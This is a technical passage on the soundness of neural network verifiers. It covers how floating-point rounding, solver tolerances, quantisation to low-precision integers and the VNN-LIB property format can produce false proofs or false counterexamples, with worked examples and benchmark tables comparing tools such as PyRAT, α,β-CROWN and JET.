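A program can change the rounding direction on a CPU, but PyTorch has no setting for this on GPUs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) says that its verifier therefore loses its soundness guarantee on GPUs. NVIDIA's chips can round an individual addition or multiplication in a chosen direction, and *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot) presents a solver called JET that uses directed rounding on a GPU. But the fast matrix libraries that PyTorch relies on round to nearest, so a developer who wants another rounding mode has to write replacement kernels and will struggle to match the libraries' speed.

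A GPU verifier could instead round to nearest and then widen its limits by the bound γₙ Σ|wᵢxᵢ| from the previous section. In that section's example of 1000 products, this would widen each limit by about 0.006 in binary32 and 10⁻¹¹ in binary64. Computing the extra sum of absolute values roughly doubles the work. Murray's certifier similarly computes its matrix norms in binary64 and tracks the error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions.

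Widening is safe only if the library computes in the stated format. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch has by default allowed convolutions on binary32 data to use TF32, a format with only 11 significant binary digits. A verifier has to switch TF32 off or allow for much larger rounding errors.

Many developers choose between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit format makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, so a false proof is much less likely but still possible. It also doubles memory use and can be far slower. NVIDIA's V100 runs 64-bit arithmetic at half its 32-bit speed, while the A10G runs it at only a small fraction. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools entered in VNN-COMP 2026, of which ten used the machine with an A10G and none used the one with a V100.

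### Solver tolerances

Verifiers based on mixed-integer programming pass most of the arithmetic to a general solver, which accepts solutions that slightly violate the constraints. Gurobi, a commercial solver that α,β-CROWN uses on some benchmarks, by default accepts a value for an integer variable if it is within 10⁻⁵ of an integer.

This matters for the ReLU encoding from the first section. Someone without good values for its limits l and u may use a large constant M instead:

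h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ M·a, h ≤ z + M(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 should switch the neuron off and force h = 0, but the solver also accepts a = 10⁻⁵ as zero. If M = 10⁴, the third constraint then becomes h ≤ 0.1, so a switched-off neuron can still pass 0.1 to the next layer.

If the final constant in the small network from the first section is 0.05 instead of 0.25, then y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.05. The smallest value of y is now 0.05, so the property y ≥ 0 still holds. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, both hidden neurons should output zero. But a solver that accepts a = 10⁻⁵ for the second neuron can set h₂ = 0.1, which gives y = −0.05, and report the origin as a counterexample. Running the network at the origin gives y = 0.05, which shows that the counterexample is false. Tight bounds on the neurons' outputs nearly eliminate this problem. In this network h₂ never exceeds 1, and replacing M with 1 reduces the error in h₂ to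 at most 10⁻⁵.

The integrality tolerance adds invalid solutions, so on its own it cannot hide a real counterexample, but the solver's optimality tolerance can. When a solver minimises y in a linear program, it stops once no variable would lower y by more than a set amount per unit of change (10⁻⁶ by default in Gurobi). If a variable could still move by 10⁴ units, the true minimum may be 0.01 lower than the reported one. A reported minimum of 0.005 would then seem to prove that y is always positive, although the true minimum could be −0.005.

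A mixed-integer solver tracks the value of the best solution it has found and a lower bound on the value of all solutions, and it stops when the two are close enough. Only the lower bound can support a proof. A verifier that uses the best solution's value instead may miss a counterexample whose value lies between the two.

| Source of error | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Lower limit on the output too high | False proof |
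| Limits on a neuron too narrow | False proof |
| Optimality tolerance | False proof |
| Best solution used as the minimum | False proof |
| Integrality tolerance | False counterexample |
| Tolerance on other constraints | False counterexample |

The table leaves out limits that are too wide, because they can stop the verifier from proving a true property but can't make it return a wrong answer. As with faulty graph optimisers, running the network on a reported counterexample exposes most false ones, except in borderline cases where the run itself depends on rounding. This check can't catch a false proof, which supplies no input to run. After rejecting a counterexample, the verifier should return unknown or keep searching, because a failed counterexample doesn't prove the property.

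Tsao and Talbot try to show that such solvers are unreliable using a system of six equations in six unknown angles. They compared Gurobi's solution with that of IBEX, a solver that encloses each true solution in a small box, and three of Gurobi's six angles fell outside the box. This is weak evidence about verification because the angles missed by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, far less than Gurobi's tolerances permit, and the equations contain sines and cosines but no ReLU. The M = 10⁴ example is a better reason for concern because ordinary tolerances produce errors large enough to change a verdict.

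### Bounds that do not depend on the solver

PyRAT computes its bounds without relying on a solver to be correct. It represents each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, and adds linear constraints on those variables to tighten the bounds. Finding a neuron's lowest value is then a linear program.

In the simplest case, the task is to minimise ε, which lies between −1 and 1, subject to ε + 0.5 ≥ 0. The answer is −0.5. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, subtracting λ(ε + 0.5) from ε cannot increase it wherever the constraint holds. Therefore

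ε ≥ min (ε − λ(ε + 0.5)) = −|1 − λ| − 0.5λ,

where the minimum is over all ε between −1 and 1. With λ = 1 the bound is exactly −0.5, and with λ = 0.9 it is −0.55. A badly chosen λ makes the bound looser but never false. Lemesle and colleagues can therefore search for good multipliers with ordinary gradient methods, whose own errors do no harm. Only the final formula needs outward rounding.

α,β-CROWN's tuned slopes have the same advantage, because every slope it may choose gives a valid bound. The danger lies in evaluating the final bound, which α,β-CROWN does without outward rounding.

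Another remedy is to use an exact solver. SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode* describes a mode for mixed-integer linear programs that combines fractions, extended precision and safe floating-point steps so that round-off cannot affect the result. The user needs a build of SCIP with an exact linear solver and must switch the mode on before loading the problem. SCIP can also write a certificate for a separate proof checker. A verifier that used this mode would still have to supply the exact weights and valid limits for each neuron, because exact solving does not correct errors in the encoding. Exact fractions also tend to grow longer during a calculation, which makes them slow for large networks.

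### Including the network's rounding

An exact solver settles the question only for the real-valued network. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, build the deployed network's rounding into the integer program. Their tool, FMIPVerify, uses intervals of real numbers to cover the results that floating-point operations can produce. This turns the floating-point network into one that computes with real intervals, which they encode as a mixed-integer linear program. In outline, an equation such as z = wx becomes

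wx − e ≤ z ≤ wx + e,

where e is a limit on the rounding error. The solver may choose any z in that range, so a proof has to cover all of them.

Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify significantly improves robustness verification of floating-point ReLU networks compared with MIPVerify, Tjeng's tool, which finds the closest adversarial example to an input or proves that none exists within a given set of changes. The verdicts are presumably more reliable rather than more numerous, because looser constraints alone cannot make more properties provable.

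The method has so far been practical only at a small scale. Murray notes that the tests used images of digits and clothing shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, a sixteenth of their original size, and networks about a tenth as large as Murray's own. This suggests that the method needs a lot of computation. Every unstable neuron still adds a yes-or-no variable, as in ordinary mixed-integer verification, and the rounding terms loosen the constraints that would help the solver rule out cases. The method also doesn't account for the solver's tolerances, so a complete guarantee would require combining an encoding of this kind with an exact solver or with safely computed bounds.

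### What current tools promise

PyRAT has the clearest guarantee about its own arithmetic, but the guarantee holds only on a CPU, and users can turn the sound mode off for speed. It applies to the real-valued network, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed one. PyRAT came third in VNN-COMP 2026 on a machine with a GPU, and its developers say it combines branch and bound with GPU computation on larger ReLU networks. The guarantee therefore may not cover its competition verdicts.

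α,β-CROWN, the winner, runs on CPUs and GPUs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Murray lists it among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, along with Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV.

DeepPoly and its relatives are older and handle rounding more carefully, using linear bounds much like CROWN's but rounding them outwards. GPUPoly does the same on graphics processors and also allows for the order of summation, as described earlier. These verifiers are incomplete, however, and Tsao and Talbot point out that people who want a complete verifier usually connect them to a mixed-integer solver, which can undo the careful rounding.

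JET is instead an interval constraint solver. It treats each step of the network as a constraint and narrows the intervals in both directions. From x = y + z, for example, it narrows x using y and z, and also y using x and z. The condition on the output can therefore narrow the range of inputs it has to search. JET then halves the widest input interval and repeats this on each half. It tests the midpoint of each box as a possible counterexample, returns unsat if it has eliminated every box, and returns unknown if undecided boxes remain that are no wider than 10⁻⁶. Because it writes a ReLU directly as a maximum, it needs neither M nor a yes-or-no variable.

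| Tool | Safeguard against its own rounding | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | Outward rounding, optional | CPU only |
| α,β-CROWN | None; choice of 32-bit or 64-bit | Not applicable |
| GPUPoly | Outward rounding with extra allowances | GPU |
| JET | Outward rounding | CPU and GPU |

### Verdicts that change with precision or hardware

GPUPoly's 32-bit results, mentioned in the previous section, are much weaker than its 64-bit results. The table gives Murray's figures for the percentage of test images that the network labelled correctly and GPUPoly proved robust.

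| Network | 64-bit GPUPoly | 32-bit GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 54.54 | 0.00 |

Careful rounding lost no proofs in 64-bit arithmetic, and a check took between 0.1 and 0.63 seconds per image on an A10 GPU. The 32-bit mode lost proofs but produced no false ones, which is consistent with soundness. The 64-bit results don't automatically apply to a network deployed in binary32, because each mode accounts only for rounding in its own format.

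Verifiers without outward rounding can fail in the other direction. Tsao and Talbot ran five tools on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark made to test whether verifiers are correct. They set a five-minute limit and switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that most tools run first. Three of the problems were small, with correct verdicts of sat, unsat and sat.

| Verifier | Small 1 | Small 2 | Small 3 |
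|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | unsat | unknown | unsat |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | unsat | unknown | unknown |
| PyRAT, CPU with sound rounding | timeout | unsat | timeout |
| PyRAT, GPU | unsat | unsat | unsat |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | sat | unsat | sat |
| Marabou, CPU | sat | timeout | sat |
| JET, CPU and GPU | sat | timeout | sat |

α,β-CROWN produced false proofs for both of the problems that have counterexamples, one of them only on the CPU. PyRAT did so for the same two problems on the GPU, while its sound CPU version ran out of time. In VNN-COMP 2025, with the counterexample searches on and a mixed-integer solver in use, α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on the whole benchmark. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that finds a counterexample first prevents a faulty proof from ever appearing, and no search finds every counterexample.

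Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding. This is plausible, especially where α,β-CROWN's verdict changed with the hardware, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. They did not vary the precision, and a programming error or mishandling an output exactly on the boundary could also produce a false unsat. Rerunning the same problems in 64-bit arithmetic would be an easy test. If the false proofs persisted, rounding would be a much less likely explanation.

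The sound tools avoided wrong answers but settled few problems. JET found two counterexamples, proved no properties, and timed out on the other seven problems. PyRAT's CPU version proved one property and timed out on the other eight. Tsao and Talbot blame the time spent constantly switching the CPU's rounding direction. A program could in principle avoid this switching by rounding up throughout and negating the rounded-up value of (−a) + (−b) to get a lower bound on a + b. JET's developers attribute their own timeouts to loose intervals and to the many small constraints into which JET breaks each weighted sum. Faster rounding would not fix either problem.

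## Networks converted to low-precision integers

Rounding errors in binary32 are usually too small to invalidate a proof with an ordinary margin. Many networks round far more coarsely because developers convert them to 8-bit integers before deployment. Small integers take up less memory, and the circuits that multiply them need less chip area and energy than floating-point circuits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) cites Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0 as an example of a computer designed for 8-bit networks.

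Quantisation replaces a real number x with the integer

q = clamp(round(x/s) + z).

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring representable values, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. The clamp replaces any result outside the format's range, which is −128 to 127 for signed 8-bit integers, with the nearest endpoint. The integer q stands for the real number s(q − z), which is within s/2 of x unless clamping changed the result. With s = 0.1 and z = 0, the number 0.54 becomes 5, which stands for 0.5, and the number 20 becomes 127, which stands for 12.7.

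Suppose one neuron computes the lead of the correct class over its rival,

y = 0.54x₁ − 0.36x₂,

and the property is that y stays positive when x₁ is within 0.1 of 1 and x₂ is within 0.1 of 1.1. The smallest value is 0.54 × 0.9 − 0.36 × 1.2 = 0.054, so the property holds. With s = 0.1 for both weights and inputs, the weights become 5 and −4. At the centre of the region the inputs are 10 and 11, and the sum 50 − 44 = 6 stands for 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the quantised neuron still chooses the correct class. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1.2, however, the sum is 45 − 48 = −3, or −0.03. An accuracy test on the original input would pass, but the neuron is no longer robust.

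### Quantised networks in ONNX

ONNX can store a quantised network in two ways. One uses operators that work directly on integers, such as QLinearMatMul. The other keeps the ordinary operators and adds QuantizeLinear nodes, which apply the formula above, and DequantizeLinear nodes, which compute s(q − z). In the second form, the example neuron looks roughly like this:

```
input    x    float32 [1, 2]
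weights  Wq   int8 [2, 1] = [[5], [-4]]
node 1   QuantizeLinear(x, 0.1, 0)     -> xq   (int8)
node 2   DequantizeLinear(xq, 0.1, 0)  -> xd   (float32)
node 3   DequantizeLinear(Wq, 0.1, 0)  -> Wd   (float32)
node 4   MatMul(xd, Wd)                -> y
```

Nodes 1 and 2 together round each input to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Since they nearly cancel, a developer whose verifier can't handle rounding may treat the pair as the identity function. Training software takes a similar shortcut because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the network from learning. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to round when computing the output but ignore the rounding when computing gradients.

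Removing the rounding nodes can lead a verifier to produce a false proof. Let x₁ lie between 0.94 and 1.06, and x₂ between 1.04 and 1.16. Without the rounding nodes, the file computes 0.5x₁ − 0.4x₂, whose minimum is 0.47 − 0.464 = 0.006, so the verifier returns unsat. At the same inputs, the actual network rounds 0.94 to 0.9 and 1.16 to 1.2, and outputs −0.03. Removing the nodes also removes the clamp, so the verified network has no upper limit on its values.

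A sound verifier can instead let the rounded value be any number within half a step of the original. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 0.006 − 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.4) = −0.039, so the verifier returns "unknown". *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) starts from the same band and adds the constraint that a rounded value can't leave the range between the rounded limits. In the example, x₁ can't round to less than 0.9, nor x₂ to more than 1.2, so the bound becomes −0.03, which is exact. If a neuron's range also crosses a clamping threshold, the method tilts the band to fit, so that one error term per neuron covers both rounding and clamping.

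Operator fusion matters more in a quantized network than in an ordinary one. ONNX Runtime replaces common patterns of quantize and dequantize nodes with integer operators. If either the original or the fused version does the multiplication in binary32, a tiny error can push a value across a rounding threshold and change the layer's output by a whole quantization step.

### Robustness and the number of bits

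Adding bits shrinks the largest possible rounding error, but the error for a particular number can still grow. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and, if ties round up, to 3/8 with three. A requirement that the value be at least 0.3 holds for the original number and with one or three bits, but fails with two. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) construct a network with four hidden neurons whose robustness is similarly lost and regained as bits are added. A proof for either the 8-bit or the 10-bit version of a network therefore doesn't cover the other.

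They also measured how often verdicts change in practice, using an 890-neuron classifier of handwritten digits. The table gives results as percentages of 244 test images, with changes of up to one or two brightness levels per pixel.

| Bits | Correctly labelled | Robust only before quantisation | Robust only after quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
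| 8 | 92.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 94.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Most of the 25% in the first row seems to be an ordinary loss of accuracy. The 6-bit network mislabels 26.6% of the unmodified images, and a mislabelled image counts as not robust. An attack can change a correct label on only 3.7% of the images, compared with 3.3% for the original network. For the other versions this share is between 2.9% and 5.3%, with no steady trend. However, the vulnerable images differ between versions, and some that are robust at 7 bits are vulnerable at 9 and 10.

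In a second experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest possible gap between the predicted scores of two students who differ only in gender. The gap was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so accuracy tests would have missed the wider gap.

### Exact verification

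One can verify the quantised network itself by encoding every integer operation for a solver. In the layers that Henzinger and colleagues study, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and bias, divides the sum by a power of two with a right bit shift, drops the fraction, and clamps the result between 0 and a maximum. Logical formulas about fixed-length strings of bits can represent all of these steps exactly, and a bit-vector SMT solver can decide such formulas.

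The bit vectors must be long enough that no sum overflows. A product of two k-bit numbers needs up to 2k bits, and adding n products needs about log₂ n more, plus one for safety. For 1000 products of 8-bit numbers, this comes to 27 bits, which fits in the 32-bit registers that most hardware uses for such sums. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) sizes its bit vectors similarly. It also separates positive from negative weights, so that each neuron needs only one subtraction, and reports that this made the solver faster.

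Exact verification is slow. For the 890-neuron classifier, Giacobbe and colleagues report a median time of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. To get these times, they grouped each long sum into a balanced tree, because with the usual left-to-right order the solver exceeded its 16-hour limit on every version above 6 bits. For a 6-bit network of the same shape, Henzinger and colleagues reduced the median to 5 seconds, with a mean of 90 seconds. They first used interval propagation to find neurons that could never reach one or both ends of the clamp, then removed the impossible cases from the formula. These times exclude problems that timed out. The method settled every image it tried at a radius of one brightness level, but only 56% at a radius of four.

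In the same paper, Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP. Verification over the reals is NP-complete, so quantisation appears to make the problem harder, but the result is easy to misread.

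*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that quantisation alone does not make verification harder than NP-complete. The proof of greater hardness relies on properties that can combine individual output bits and on a bit width specified separately from the network. Writing down a width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits, but every value in the network then has a million bits. If the network is already stored in its low-precision format, the problem is NP-complete even for bit-level properties, because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network. For linear properties, such as local robustness, it is NP-complete even when the width is specified separately.

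The complexity class therefore doesn't explain why exact solvers for quantised networks are slow. A better explanation, which Henzinger and colleagues also give, is that rounding turns each activation function into a step function. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, and the linear programming methods that work well on ReLU networks help little.

### Carrying a proof over

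It may be cheaper to keep the proof for the original network and bound the effect of quantisation. As in Murray's condition for floating-point rounding, the proof carries over if its margin is larger than the possible change:

m > E.

Here m is the smallest margin that the proof guarantees over D, and E is an upper bound on how far quantisation can move the margin at any input in D. If E bounds the change in each class score instead, m must exceed 2E, because the two scores can move in opposite directions.

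In the example neuron, quantisation lowers y by 0.04x₁ + 0.04x₂, which is at most 0.092 over the region. This exceeds the certified margin of 0.054, so the proof doesn't carry over to the quantised neuron. If the weights use a scale of 0.05 instead, they become 0.55 and −0.35, and y changes by at most 0.023, which is small enough for the proof to carry over. The example considers only inputs that are multiples of 0.1. In general, E must also include the effect of rounding the inputs.

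Finding a small enough E is difficult. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results gives much wider bounds than necessary. Over the region, the original neuron's output lies between 0.054 and 0.234, and the quantised one's between −0.03 and 0.15. Subtracting the original's range from the quantised one's allows a difference anywhere from −0.264 to 0.096, although the true difference is always between −0.092 and −0.076.

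Debbas and colleagues bound the difference for ten ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. They represent values as zonotopes (sums of shared variables, as in PyRAT), with or without extra linear constraints. For comparison, they run an existing tool, QEBVerif, in a mode that tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the difference and the average time.

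| Input radius | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 (1 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 6/256 | 7.7 (1 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 13/256 | 175.0 (3 ms) | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
| 26/256 | 1108.4 (3 ms) | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

The new methods are fast and, at small radii, tighter than QEBVerif. At larger radii, all three are very loose. At 19/256, both zonotope bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the rounding step becomes 16 times smaller, so they must mostly reflect the approximations made in analysing each network and hardly reflect quantisation. Debbas and colleagues gave the two networks the same input variables, but this left the average almost unchanged, so the looseness presumably arises at the activation functions. All the experiments centre on one input point and measure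 the width of the bounds, not how many proofs would carry over.

If a proof has too little margin to carry over to the quantised network, that network may still be robust, and a user can verify it directly. Checking whether two networks are equivalent in a more general sense is a separate problem, discussed later with methods for tying a proof to a program.

### Training for the quantised form

Developers can also train the network so that its quantised version is easy to verify. Lechner and colleagues run interval propagation on the integer network during training, with rounding and clamping included. Both operations preserve order, as ReLU does, so the intervals remain valid. Training rewards the network for keeping the lower limit of the correct class's score above the upper limit of every other class's score.

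The paper's verifier uses the same intervals. If they are too wide and a quick search finds no counterexample, the verifier halves the input region, as JET does, and tries again. The splitting must end because the region contains finitely many integer inputs and the intervals are exact for a single input. Over the reals, splitting is not guaranteed to end.

Lechner and colleagues certified 95.6% of MNIST images and 59.8% of Fashion MNIST images at a radius of four brightness levels, using 8-bit networks and a limit of 20 seconds per image. The corresponding figures from Henzinger and colleagues were 53% and 36%, for smaller networks trained without Lechner and colleagues' method. Almost all of the gain came from the training. On Fashion MNIST, splitting the input reduced the share of undecided images only from 19.23% to 18.51%.

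The method performed poorly on CIFAR-10. One setting gave a network with 83.1% accuracy and no certified images, and another gave 30.0% accuracy with 22.4% certified. The intervals grew until they reached the ends of the integer range, where the clamp makes the gradient zero and learning stops.

Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, use the fact that rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. Their method, CACTUS, looks for a harmful shift of the weights within a fixed limit and trains the network to withstand it. For a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, conversion to 8-bit integers had the following effect on the percentage of certified images:

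| Training method | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certified training | 35.13 | 1.12 |
| Lechner and colleagues' method | 22.53 | 20.75 |
| CACTUS | 32.65 | 28.81 |

The collapse in the first row may exaggerate the danger. Converting the same network to 16-bit floating point reduced its accuracy from 52.38% to 45.35%, whereas such a conversion normally has almost no effect, so the conversion procedure may have been unusually harsh. Xu and Singh's supporting theorem treats quantisation as a shift in the weights, so it doesn't cover the rounding of activations. They certified the networks with α,β-CROWN, and the certificates extend to an integer program only if the model that α,β-CROWN analysed included that rounding.

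### The case for fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point arithmetic represents every number as an integer multiple of a fixed step, as quantised networks do. Szász and colleagues mention it as another way to achieve practically sound verification, because its rounding errors have a known limit. It matters at least as much here that integer addition is associative as long as nothing overflows, so instruction width, thread timing and batch size can't change a sum.

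Integer arithmetic helps verifiers too. Giacobbe and colleagues could regroup their sums into balanced trees only because integer addition gives the same result in any grouping. A verifier can also compute its own integer sums exactly in binary64, which represents every integer up to 2⁵³.

Whether overflow occurs also depends on the hardware, however. On some x86 processors, ONNX Runtime multiplies 8-bit numbers with an instruction that adds the products in pairs and stores each total as a signed 16-bit number. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, which exceeds the 16-bit maximum of 32,767, so the instruction returns 32,767. The result can then depend on which products are paired. Restricting the weights to 7 bits avoids the problem.

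Runtimes can also disagree when they rescale values between layers. The scale of a sum of products is the weight scale times the input scale, and the runtime has to convert the sum to the next layer's scale. The conversion factor is seldom a power of two. One runtime may multiply by it in binary32, while another uses an integer multiplication followed by a shift. Near a rounding threshold, their results can differ by one quantization step.

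Rounding modes cause similar differences. Halving −5 gives −2.5, which becomes −3 when rounded down and −2 when rounded towards zero. Giacobbe and colleagues define their rounding as towards zero but encode it as a right shift, which rounds negative numbers down. A ReLU applied immediately afterwards would remove the difference, but their networks add the bias first. Henzinger and colleagues describe their rounding as "to the nearest" value, but their formula rounds down. ONNX's QuantizeLinear rounds to the nearest integer, and ties to the even one. Alsmann and colleagues include the rounding mode and the treatment of overflow in the definition of an arithmetic, so by their definition two programs that differ in either are running different networks.

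Many quantised networks also compute some operations, such as softmax, in floating point, and those operations still have all the problems described earlier. The scales can vary too, because ONNX's DynamicQuantizeLinear computes the scale from the smallest and largest values in the data it receives. If the data is a batch, an input with unusually large values makes the steps coarser for all the others, and the output for an image can again depend on the images processed with it.

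## How the property is written down

A verifier reads the property from a second file. If that file is wrong, even a verifier that works correctly can prove something the user did not mean. VNN-COMP has required the VNN-LIB format for these files since 2021. Version 1.0 was so loosely defined that tools interpreted it differently, and it could express so little that people altered their networks to fit it. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, fixes much of this, but it cannot ensure that a solver accounts for rounding.

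### A version 1.0 query

VNN-LIB borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers that decide logical formulas. For the small network from the first section and the property y ≥ 0, a version 1.0 file looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
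(assert (< Y_0 0.0))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the inputs and Y_0 is the output. The query describes a counterexample, so the last line states the opposite of the property. No pair of inputs satisfies the query, so the correct verdict is unsat.

As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, users have to negate the property by hand. This is easy to get wrong. Demarchi and colleagues use the example of a cruise-control network whose suggested acceleration must stay between −3 and 1. A counterexample has an acceleration below −3 or above 1, so the last line should be

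```
(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

Suppose the user writes two separate assertions instead. All assertions must hold together, and no number is both below −3 and above 1. The verifier will correctly return unsat for any network, and the user will take this as a proof.

Forgetting to negate is less dangerous. The verifier then searches for an input with an acceptable acceleration, almost certainly finds one, and returns sat. Anyone who checks the supposed counterexample will see that its acceleration is acceptable. The mistake is easy to make, though, because published accounts differ. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output part of a property as the set of safe outputs, but under VNN-COMP's rules the file defines a counterexample.

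### Four faults

Roy and colleagues list four faults in version 1.0: it has no formal syntax, can express too few properties, cannot specify number types, and has no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem.

There was no formal syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. The Python package *vnnlib* is meant to accept everything that the competition's example parser did and more, so a file that works with it may fail in other tools. Variable names also followed two conventions. Demarchi and colleagues require them to match the tensor names in the ONNX file, while Roy and colleagues describe the convention used above, with X for inputs and Y for outputs.

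Custom parsers have continued to cause problems. When Agate, a new verifier, was submitted to VNN-COMP 2026, its parser did not support strict inequalities. A user could work around this by changing < to ≤ in the last line of the small network's query, which makes an output of exactly 0 count as a counterexample. An unsat verdict would still prove y ≥ 0, but for a network whose smallest output is exactly 0, the correct verdict would change from unsat to sat.

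The lack of number types is less obvious because the file contains the word "Real". Competition files declare every variable as "Real", even when the network runs in binary32, so the declaration doesn't specify whether a verifier has to account for rounding.

The files are also too long to proofread. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics needs a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, because the network has 792 inputs and each needs its own bounds.

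### Networks altered to fit the language

Version 1.0 assumes a single network with one input tensor and one output tensor, and its properties mostly compare outputs with constants or with each other. People who needed something else often moved part of the property into the network.

LinearizeNN, a VNN-COMP benchmark, concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The property is that the network's output stays close to a linear function of its input, so the permitted range changes with the input. In a simplified version with one input, f(x) must stay within 0.1 of 2x + 1. The benchmark's makers added a skip connection, which carries the input past the network to the output, and then a linear layer. The new file in effect computes

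g(x) = f(x) − 2x − 1,

and the query only has to compare g(x) with −0.1 and 0.1.

The ml4acopf benchmark puts part of its property in the ONNX file. Its network predicts how to run an electricity grid, and the property limits how far the prediction may violate physical constraints, such as the maximum power on a line. Computing a violation requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the ONNX file contains the formulas as a second component alongside the network. The query compares the computed violation with a threshold. A mistake in a formula would change what a proof means, and a reader could not detect it from the query.

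People also merged files, as described earlier, to compare several networks or several runs of one network. For instance, one can check that a larger input never gives a smaller output by putting two copies of the network in one file and comparing their outputs. Roy and colleagues object that merging also stops the solver from sharing bounds between the copies.

In all these cases, the verified file differs from the deployed one. If the verified file contains the deployed network's nodes and weights unchanged, anyone can extract that part and compare it with the original. In real arithmetic, the proof then also applies to the deployed network, as long as the added nodes are correct. In floating point it may not, because a runtime may fuse the added nodes with the network's own and round differently.

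A network's properties do not automatically carry over to a newly trained replacement. The NN4Sys benchmark includes a database index that originally consisted of several networks, with the first one's prediction determining which network ran next. Verifiers could not easily handle that switch, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to replace them all.

### Moving the property or moving the network

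Under the original ACAS Xu property 1, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500 when the intruder is distant and slow. The network's output is normalised, so the usual query uses 3.99 instead. CAISAR, a verification platform, automates this conversion. Users write the property in the original units, and CAISAR builds a new ONNX file with extra nodes that normalise the inputs and convert the outputs back.

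*The CAISAR Platform* tests ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network, with both the usual normalised queries and the new files.

| Verifier | Usual queries | New files |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 proved, 4 timeouts | 2 proved, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 8 proved, 2 counterexamples | 6 proved, 1 counterexample, 3 crashes |
| Marabou's Python interface | 6 proved, 2 counterexamples, 2 timeouts | 4 counterexamples, 6 timeouts |

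All four counterexamples in the last cell are false, as is one of the two in the cell beside it. The cause is unclear. Marabou's Python interface printed warnings about floating-point arithmetic on one property, and it handles ONNX operators differently from Marabou's main program. CAISAR also writes its numbers in binary64, although the networks use binary32. PyRAT and nnenum never contradicted their earlier verdicts, which suggests that the new files are correct and that the fault lies in the interface. The new files are harder to verify, partly because CAISAR splits each vector into single numbers, while verifiers work fastest on large tensors.

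Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, instead leave the network alone and rewrite the query. In their example, a user states a property of two numbers a₀ and a₁, but the network receives

x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁.

A query can contain only the network's inputs and outputs, so the compiler solves these equations for a₀ and a₁. The user's condition a₀ > 0 then becomes 0.5(x₀ + x₁) > 0. The compiler can undo normalisation the same way, by converting limits in physical units into limits on the network's inputs.

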